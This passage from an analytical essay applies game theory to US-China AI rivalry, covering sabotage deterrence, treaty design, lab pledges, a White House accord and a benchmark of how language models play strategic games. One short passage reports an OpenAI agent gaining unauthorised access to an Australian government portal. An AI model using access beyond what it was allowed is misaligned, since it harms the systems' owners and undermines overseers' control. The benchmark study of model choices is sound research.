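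Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspectors to see. Espionage could make the threat credible without inspectors, but only if spies already see enough. Jason Ross Arnold raises the same difficulty in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at things states can count, such as chip production and large concentrations of computing power. The threat would then enforce much the same limits as a verified pause.

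### Damage that lasts

Nuclear retaliation would almost certainly succeed, and no country could recover from it quickly, but a sabotaged AI project may be able to start again. According to MIRI's essay, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. If sabotage stops 70% of a project's attempts, it will stop three in a row only about a third of the time, though each failure makes the next attempt more expensive.

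Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the most advanced projects depend on a few enormous data centres, and that protecting these would take so much time and effort that a state would become much less competitive. These arguments are partly about different tasks, since crippling a country's whole AI industry is far harder than interrupting its leading project.

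Whether an interruption is enough depends on the gap between the rivals. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a state becomes dominant through its lead over others, not by reaching a fixed level of AI. A six-month delay could therefore be decisive if the saboteur is six months behind and keeps working. But it would achieve little if the saboteur were far behind or had stopped its own research to honour an agreement.

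### Is this a game of chicken?

Suppose state A is close to building superintelligence and its rival, state B, has begun to sabotage the project. A can stop or press on, and B can give way or stand firm. If A presses on and B stands firm, they risk a war.

| | B gives way | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 3, 5 |
| **A presses on** | 10, −20 | −10, −10 |

A's payoffs are ordered as in chicken, with confrontation as its worst outcome. B's are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, because B would rather risk war (−10) than let A dominate it (−20). B therefore stands firm whatever A does, and A does better by stopping. MAIM depends on this difference. If B also preferred submission to the risk of war (with an S of −5, for example), both would be playing chicken, and A could win by convincing B that A would never stop.

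Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, protect its data centres and hide its progress. Official US nuclear policy in 2018 already left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Faced with that threat, China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney call the strategy risky, but they don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed lines.

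Delaney later divided the argument into three claims: that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, that it responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. He puts these at about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, which makes all three together about 25% likely. These figures are one researcher's judgement, and they may leave out the best case, in which the threat alone restrains the United States and China never has to attack.

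The table also assumes that B doesn't build superintelligence itself once A has stopped. If B did, A's payoff for stopping might fall from 3 to −20, and A would keep building it too. Delaney likewise expects that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own. B therefore has to promise not to build superintelligence as well as threaten sabotage, and the threat doesn't make that promise more believable.

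### Acting on a suspicion

B will rarely be certain that A's project would let A dominate B. Suppose the chance is *d*, and B otherwise keeps the status quo. Giving way is then worth 4 − 24*d* to B, so a confrontation worth −10 is better only if *d* is above about 58%. Covert sabotage with little risk of war might be worth 2 to B, and B would choose it over giving way if *d* were above about 8%.

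Hendrycks and colleagues recommend an *escalation ladder*, a sequence of increasingly severe responses. Threats to take the mild steps are believable because those steps carry little risk, but a determined state can absorb them. The severe steps would do enough damage to deter, but a state needs much better evidence before it will risk a war. As Delaney notes, escalating gradually can show resolve and leave time to negotiate. It also gives the target time to protect its project.

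Mazarr and his RAND colleagues doubt that intelligence on a rival's progress could ever justify starting a war. They warn that each side would watch the other almost to the point of paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor intelligence and sudden advances make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that clear lines and regular talks would reduce that danger.

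A state could attack a rival's AI programme without ever having heard of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). But the RAND objection also concerns the incentives the doctrine creates, which Mazarr says invert the logic of nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, each superpower could wait out an ambiguous warning because enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that waits may lose its chance to stop a rival, because a rival that reaches superintelligence first may be able to block any attack.

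Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works by pre-emption, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that nuclear deterrence survived even when its assumptions came under strain. The Iranian case shows that states sabotage programmes they fear. It is weaker evidence of how two nuclear powers would treat each other, because Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

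### When both sides sabotage anyway

MAIM works only if a state can avoid sabotage by holding back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), begins with a game in which holding back doesn't prevent sabotage. The United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but both choose sabotage because the game is a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

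Invented payoffs can illustrate this. Suppose each side gets 4 from cooperation, and sabotage takes 2 from the victim and gives the attacker 1. Then T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 2. Each side gains 1 from sabotage whatever the other does, so sabotage is no longer a penalty for racing. If a state expects to be sabotaged even if it holds back, and this lowers its status quo payoff in the deterrence example from 4 to 2, *q* has to exceed 0.67 instead of 0.5.

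Abecassis has seen something similar in tabletop exercises, where people play the parts of governments. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He had not yet seen sabotage stop either side's development. A few exercises can't show what real governments would do, but these results fit Root's first game better than they fit deterrence.

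Root then adds repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and each makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated rounds usually help sustain restraint, but they can undermine it when cheating once might win a permanent advantage, as it might with wonder weapons.

Root's final model adds dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to others, which could make cooperation on nonproliferation worthwhile. In the invented example, suppose that each side's sabotage adds a shared danger that lowers both countries' payoffs by 1.5, perhaps because it makes their programmes more secretive and hurried. The payoffs become T = 3.5, R = 4, P = 0 and S = 0.5, and restraint is best whatever the rival does. If one side's sabotage is instead enough to create the full danger, and sabotage by the second adds nothing to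 it, P is 1.5 and the game is a stag hunt with a trust threshold of 0.67. Shared danger can therefore remove the gain from sabotaging a cooperative rival while each side is still afraid to cooperate first.

### Making an attack less useful

Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, starts with American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each country would also watch the other closely, avoid falling far behind, and protect its infrastructure and society against AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled forces. These measures mainly raise the payoff S, so a state has less to fear from a rival's lead.

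Much of what Mazarr proposes conflicts directly with MAIM. He wants states to disperse and fortify their data centres, while Hendrycks and colleagues want them to stay exposed, much as the superpowers once agreed to limit their missile defences. Hendrycks and Khoja would take it as a sign of hostile intentions if a state fortified its projects and refused inspection. But a peaceful state might fortify its projects because it feared sabotage, and its rival could mistake that precaution for a bid for dominance.

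The choice between the two proposals depends partly on how suddenly superintelligence would give one side an advantage. Mazarr expects it to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with no single moment at which one country could disarm the other. If so, states have little reason to attack and have time to strengthen their defences. If AI that improves itself could instead give one country a decisive lead within months, fortifying data centres would make a bid for dominance harder to stop, and a frightened rival might attack before the fortifications were finished.

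## What changes when firms, other countries and AI advisers also play?

An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI could fail even if both leaders wanted it. A third country could race to develop AI, a company could evade the limits, or a legislature could refuse to approve them.

Suppose a state in a stag hunt needs to be 80% sure that its rival will hold back before it will do the same. If it has nine rivals and any one of them could make cooperation fail by racing, it needs to be 80% sure that all nine will hold back. If they choose independently, it has to be about 97.6% sure of each.

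If one country's racing does only part of the harm, each country is tempted to leave the restraint to others. Suppose holding back lowers a country's own payoff by 4 and adds 1 to the payoff of each of ten countries, including itself. If all ten hold back, each gets 10 − 4, or 6 (R), and if none does, each gets nothing (P). A country that races while the other nine hold back gets 9 (T), and one that holds back alone gets −3 (S). This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players, and retaliation hurts the countries that retaliate. If nine countries punish a single cheat by racing too, each gives up the payoff of 5 it would get by continuing to hold back.

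A treaty can require a minimum number of members before it takes effect. This protects early signatories from S, because they give up nothing until enough others have signed. If the minimum is five, the fifth country raises its own payoff from 0 to 1 by joining. A sixth country has no reason to join, since it gets 5 as an outsider and would get only 2 as a member.

A minimum of ten would solve this only if the other nine countries would abandon the treaty when one refused, so that each country had to choose between 6 and nothing. But the nine would get 5 each by going ahead anyway, and a country that expects them to do so will stay out and collect 9. Five is the highest minimum the members could credibly insist on, because four members would only break even if they went ahead without a fifth.

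### How trade restrictions changed the ozone treaty

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett explains how the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, overcame this problem. The protocol could take effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. It also restricted members' trade with non-members in these chemicals and in some products containing them.

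To see what such restrictions do, suppose that each member and each outsider lose 1 for every country they can no longer trade with:

| Other countries already in | Join, free trade | Stay out, free trade | Join, restricted trade | Stay out, restricted trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −12 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

With free trade, a country is always better off staying out of the agreement. With restricted trade, an outsider gains nothing from other countries' restraint, because each new member also stops trading with it. Joining is better once seven others have joined, so the game has two equilibria, as in a stag hunt, one where everyone joins and one where nobody does. If the agreement takes effect only with at least eight members, signing early is safe, because neither the limits nor the trade restrictions apply until joining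 is worthwhile.

Members lose trade too, so they might not carry out the threat. Barrett responds that the restrictions also stopped production from moving to countries outside the treaty, which would have undone some of the members' cuts. Enforcing the restrictions was therefore partly in the members' own interest.

Every country eventually joined, so the members rarely had to use the trade restrictions. It is hard to say how much the restrictions achieved by themselves, because other conditions were also favourable. Barrett points out that the United States stood to gain from cutting these chemicals even if it acted alone. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and from 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay for the change.

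### A Montreal Protocol for AI

The closest equivalent for AI would be access to advanced chips. Only countries that accepted limits and inspections would be able to buy them. Current American export controls withhold chips from China without offering it a way to qualify through restraint.

Unconditional controls may slow a rival down, but they don't reward it for slowing down voluntarily. Take a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and suppose that losing access to chips lowers China's payoff by 3. If China loses access whatever it does, its payoffs become 2, 0, −2 and −3, and racing is still its better choice. If it loses access only when it races, T falls to 2 and P to −2, while R stays at 3 and S at 0. China then does better by holding back, whatever the United States does.

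A conditional offer would be hard to make. The United States would have to sell its best chips to its main competitor, and a government that worries about relative gains may dislike that more than it values the agreement. The threat to withhold chips would also weaken as China made more of its own. And a single country that raced to superintelligence might undo the restraint of all the others, whereas if nine of ten countries stop producing a chemical, they still get most of the benefit.

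Companies may be easier to influence in this way than a rival government. According to the editors' introduction to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the "AI cartel" that Vaynman and Volpe propose would rely partly on exclusion from markets, and governments could also provide resources to help companies comply. But the cartel is meant to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, so it would still need a separate agreement on how fast anyone could develop either.

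### Bargaining at home and abroad

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a *two-level game*. A leader bargains with a foreign government at one level and with domestic legislators, officials and interest groups at the other. The agreements a leader could get accepted at home form what Putnam called the country's *win-set*. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

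Suppose AI agreements are rated from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete pause). Domestic politics would allow the American leader to accept anything up to 4. It would allow the Chinese leader to accept anything from 3 to 8, because limits below 3 would not justify the inspections. The two leaders can agree on anything between 3 and 4. If an election lowers the American maximum to 2, they can agree on nothing, even if both privately want a 5. An observer could easily mistake this for deadlock, in which both sides prefer no agreement.

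A small win-set can also be an advantage. An American negotiator who can't get more than a 4 accepted at home can credibly refuse a Chinese demand for 6. But if both sides have small win-sets, or pretend to, they may miss a deal that both would have accepted.

Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a leader chooses to break an agreement, from involuntary defection, in which he cannot deliver what he promised. President Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II missile treaty in 1979, but the Senate never approved it. Both countries still largely kept to its limits for several years. A costly signal of good intentions doesn't help much when the risk is involuntary defection, because the rival may already believe that the leader is sincere and doubt only his ability to deliver.

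The chip dispute of November 2026 partly fit this pattern. HeadTopics reports that Trump put off tougher limits before his trip to Shenzhen, saying he didn't want to insult China just before arriving. His administration still tightened its controls on 16 November. The Treasury and State Departments had helped draft the new rule, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* in The Straits Times. In the same article, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero suggests that Beijing blames divisions within the administration. If she is right, China had a reason to forgive the move, as it would forgive an accident in a repeated game. Retaliation might have weakened the officials it hoped to work with.

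Trump's Republican Party had also just lost ground in the midterm elections. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said the losses had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in that conclusion. Even if Wu is right, Trump has only two years left in office, and an AI agreement might have to last much longer.

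Both governments have also made restraint harder to defend at home. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called similar warnings fearmongering to help the United States. Anyone who proposes limits in either country therefore risks appearing to serve the other. The rhetoric had softened by late September, but a politician who opposed an agreement could easily revive it.

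### What the laboratories have promised

AI companies also play a game with each other, and their governments have so far relied on voluntary commitments to regulate much of it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

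This is a conditional strategy, but unlike tit-for-tat, it depends on Anthropic's position in the race rather than on what its rivals do. If a close rival held back, Anthropic would not do the same, at least until it had pulled ahead. If every company followed this rule, only a clear leader would pause, so nobody would pause in a close race. The rule fits the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which a state with a large enough lead can risk pausing alone. It may also be more believable than the old pledge, because honouring that pledge in a close race would have badly hurt Anthropic.

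Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called in September for companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. He set out three steps:

- Each leading company gives independent evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine training.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
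- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did. By Kydd's test, this could be a costly signal, because a careless company has more to fear from resident evaluators than a careful one does. But making the announcement required little. A careless company faces a serious risk only once evaluators arrive, and only if they can see what matters and report it freely. Access is also a form of verification, but a company could let evaluators observe it accurately and still race.

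Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would adopt the same measure, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This resembles reciprocity, but each company has only made a promise, and neither promised to slow down if the other did. The promises would still be useful if both companies kept them, because companies that can check each other's training are more likely to keep an agreement to limit it.

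That agreement would be the second step. Amodei acknowledges in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that parts of it would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law is one likely obstacle, since rivals who agree to delay better products can look like a cartel. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting China's access to chips. The companies' restraint therefore depends partly on a contest between governments, which the companies don't control.

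Elon Musk, whose company xAI is also in the race, endorsed the call but added that research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. A company that did this would give up revenue but keep its technical lead. Its competitors would also know less about its progress, which would make it easier to cheat on a slowdown.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes principles for legislation. A law could lower T for every American company at once, so none would have to trust the others to keep a pledge, but it would not bind companies in China.

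Amodei also argues that good practices can spread through competition. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If so, the recruiting benefit of safety measures sometimes justifies their expense. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the effect is real but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and so encourages others to race. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place. This is a fair objection, though a company that fell far behind might struggle to attract the recruits this method depends on.

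### What the governments have agreed

On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies promised to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the controls, bring in external auditors and have independent board committees oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it has no penalties or supervising agency and does not specify what the auditors must test.

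Signing was therefore cheap talk. A company that intended to ignore the accord would have signed it as readily as one that intended to comply, and refusing would have been embarrassing. The accord also doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

Later steps have made the accord slightly more demanding. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the month and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders can see whether a company has named an auditor on time, but they will find it harder to judge the quality of the audit.

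The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could add a legal penalty to the embarrassment a company might face for publicly claiming to have controls it lacked. The agency is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Nobody has yet tested whether the accord's promises are specific enough to support such a penalty.

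The United States and China had announced their own AI dialogue a few days before the accord, after Trump and Xi met in Washington. They agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by November, and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said both governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text that ChinaTechNews quotes uses the term "AI".

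A government that planned to race would also agree to talk, so agreeing reveals little about its motives. The incident channel can still be useful. ChinaTechNews reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June. If something similar happened to a Chinese ministry, Beijing could mistake an out-of-control program for an American attack. A quick and believable explanation might prevent retaliation, just as better information prevents false alarms in a repeated game. But a government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so it works best when the other side can verify the explanation.

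By November the plans were a little more specific. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected America and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods would not commit either government to delay a model that fails a test.

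Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese account it quotes mentions human control of AI in general, but not the military details. Neither country can easily verify whether a person approved the other army's decisions. Both may keep the promise anyway, because most commanders have their own reasons to stay in control of their weapons, but in that case the two countries give up little by making it.

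The summit produced no major breakthrough. Trump said there that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

China's extension of its pause on the minerals ban is closer to reciprocity than anything in the AI dialogue, but it concerned trade. In the AI dialogue, neither government has given up a training run, a data centre or anything else that a state determined to race would want to keep.

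### When language models make the choice

Governments may also consult AI systems about moves like these. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how language models choose in such games. They started from a public catalogue of AI risks and had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 turn the suitable ones into short stories, each with the payoffs of a known game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate, without knowing what the rival state will choose. After filtering, they had 1,535 stories, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 379 games of chicken and 317 stag hunts.

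Fifteen models each played both sides of every story once. Cobben and colleagues counted how often they chose the actions that gave the two sides the highest total payoff, which in a prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt means mutual restraint. A selection of the results:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
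| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Models differ so much that a government's choice of adviser could matter as much as the payoffs. But a high score doesn't always mean good advice. If a state followed Claude 4.5 Opus in a prisoner's dilemma while its rival followed Grok 4.1 Fast, it would get S, the payoff for cooperating while the other side defects, almost every time. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, scores fell by 6 points on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

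The low scores in the stag hunt are more troubling, because restraint there serves a state's own interest if it trusts its rival enough. But the benchmark counts restraint as correct no matter how much trust it requires. A cautious adviser who chose to race when restraint required 90% confidence in the rival would lose marks for a defensible decision.

The models' answers also depended on how the game was presented. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories made the models more likely to pick equilibrium strategies in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, and the share of jointly best choices fell by 10.6 percentage points. When given only the payoffs, the models chose to race in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. An official who asks for advice with a payoff table may therefore get a more aggressive answer than one who describes the situation in words.

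Cobben and colleagues also tested possible remedies on six of the models by adding them to the stories. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a choice to each side produced the largest gain, raising the share of jointly best choices by 31 percentage points. Messages and binding contracts helped a little overall, but in chicken they increased crashes from 6% of games to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. A model told that the other side would swerve often drove straight on, which is a sensible reply to a rival who has promised to yield. A promise of restraint can therefore invite racing when the game is chicken. The mediator's success is less informative, because the models were simply told that the mediator was trustworthy, while two rival governments would first have to find such a mediator.

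The experiment differs greatly from real diplomacy. GPT-5.1 wrote the stories and also judged which were good enough to keep, though two people who classified a sample of 30 agreed with each other on 26. The models played a single round with nothing at stake. A later revision of the paper used newer Claude models to judge the players' reasoning, but the players were still models from 2025 or earlier, and their providers had already withdrawn two of them. A government would have to test the model it used on the kinds of questions its officials ask.
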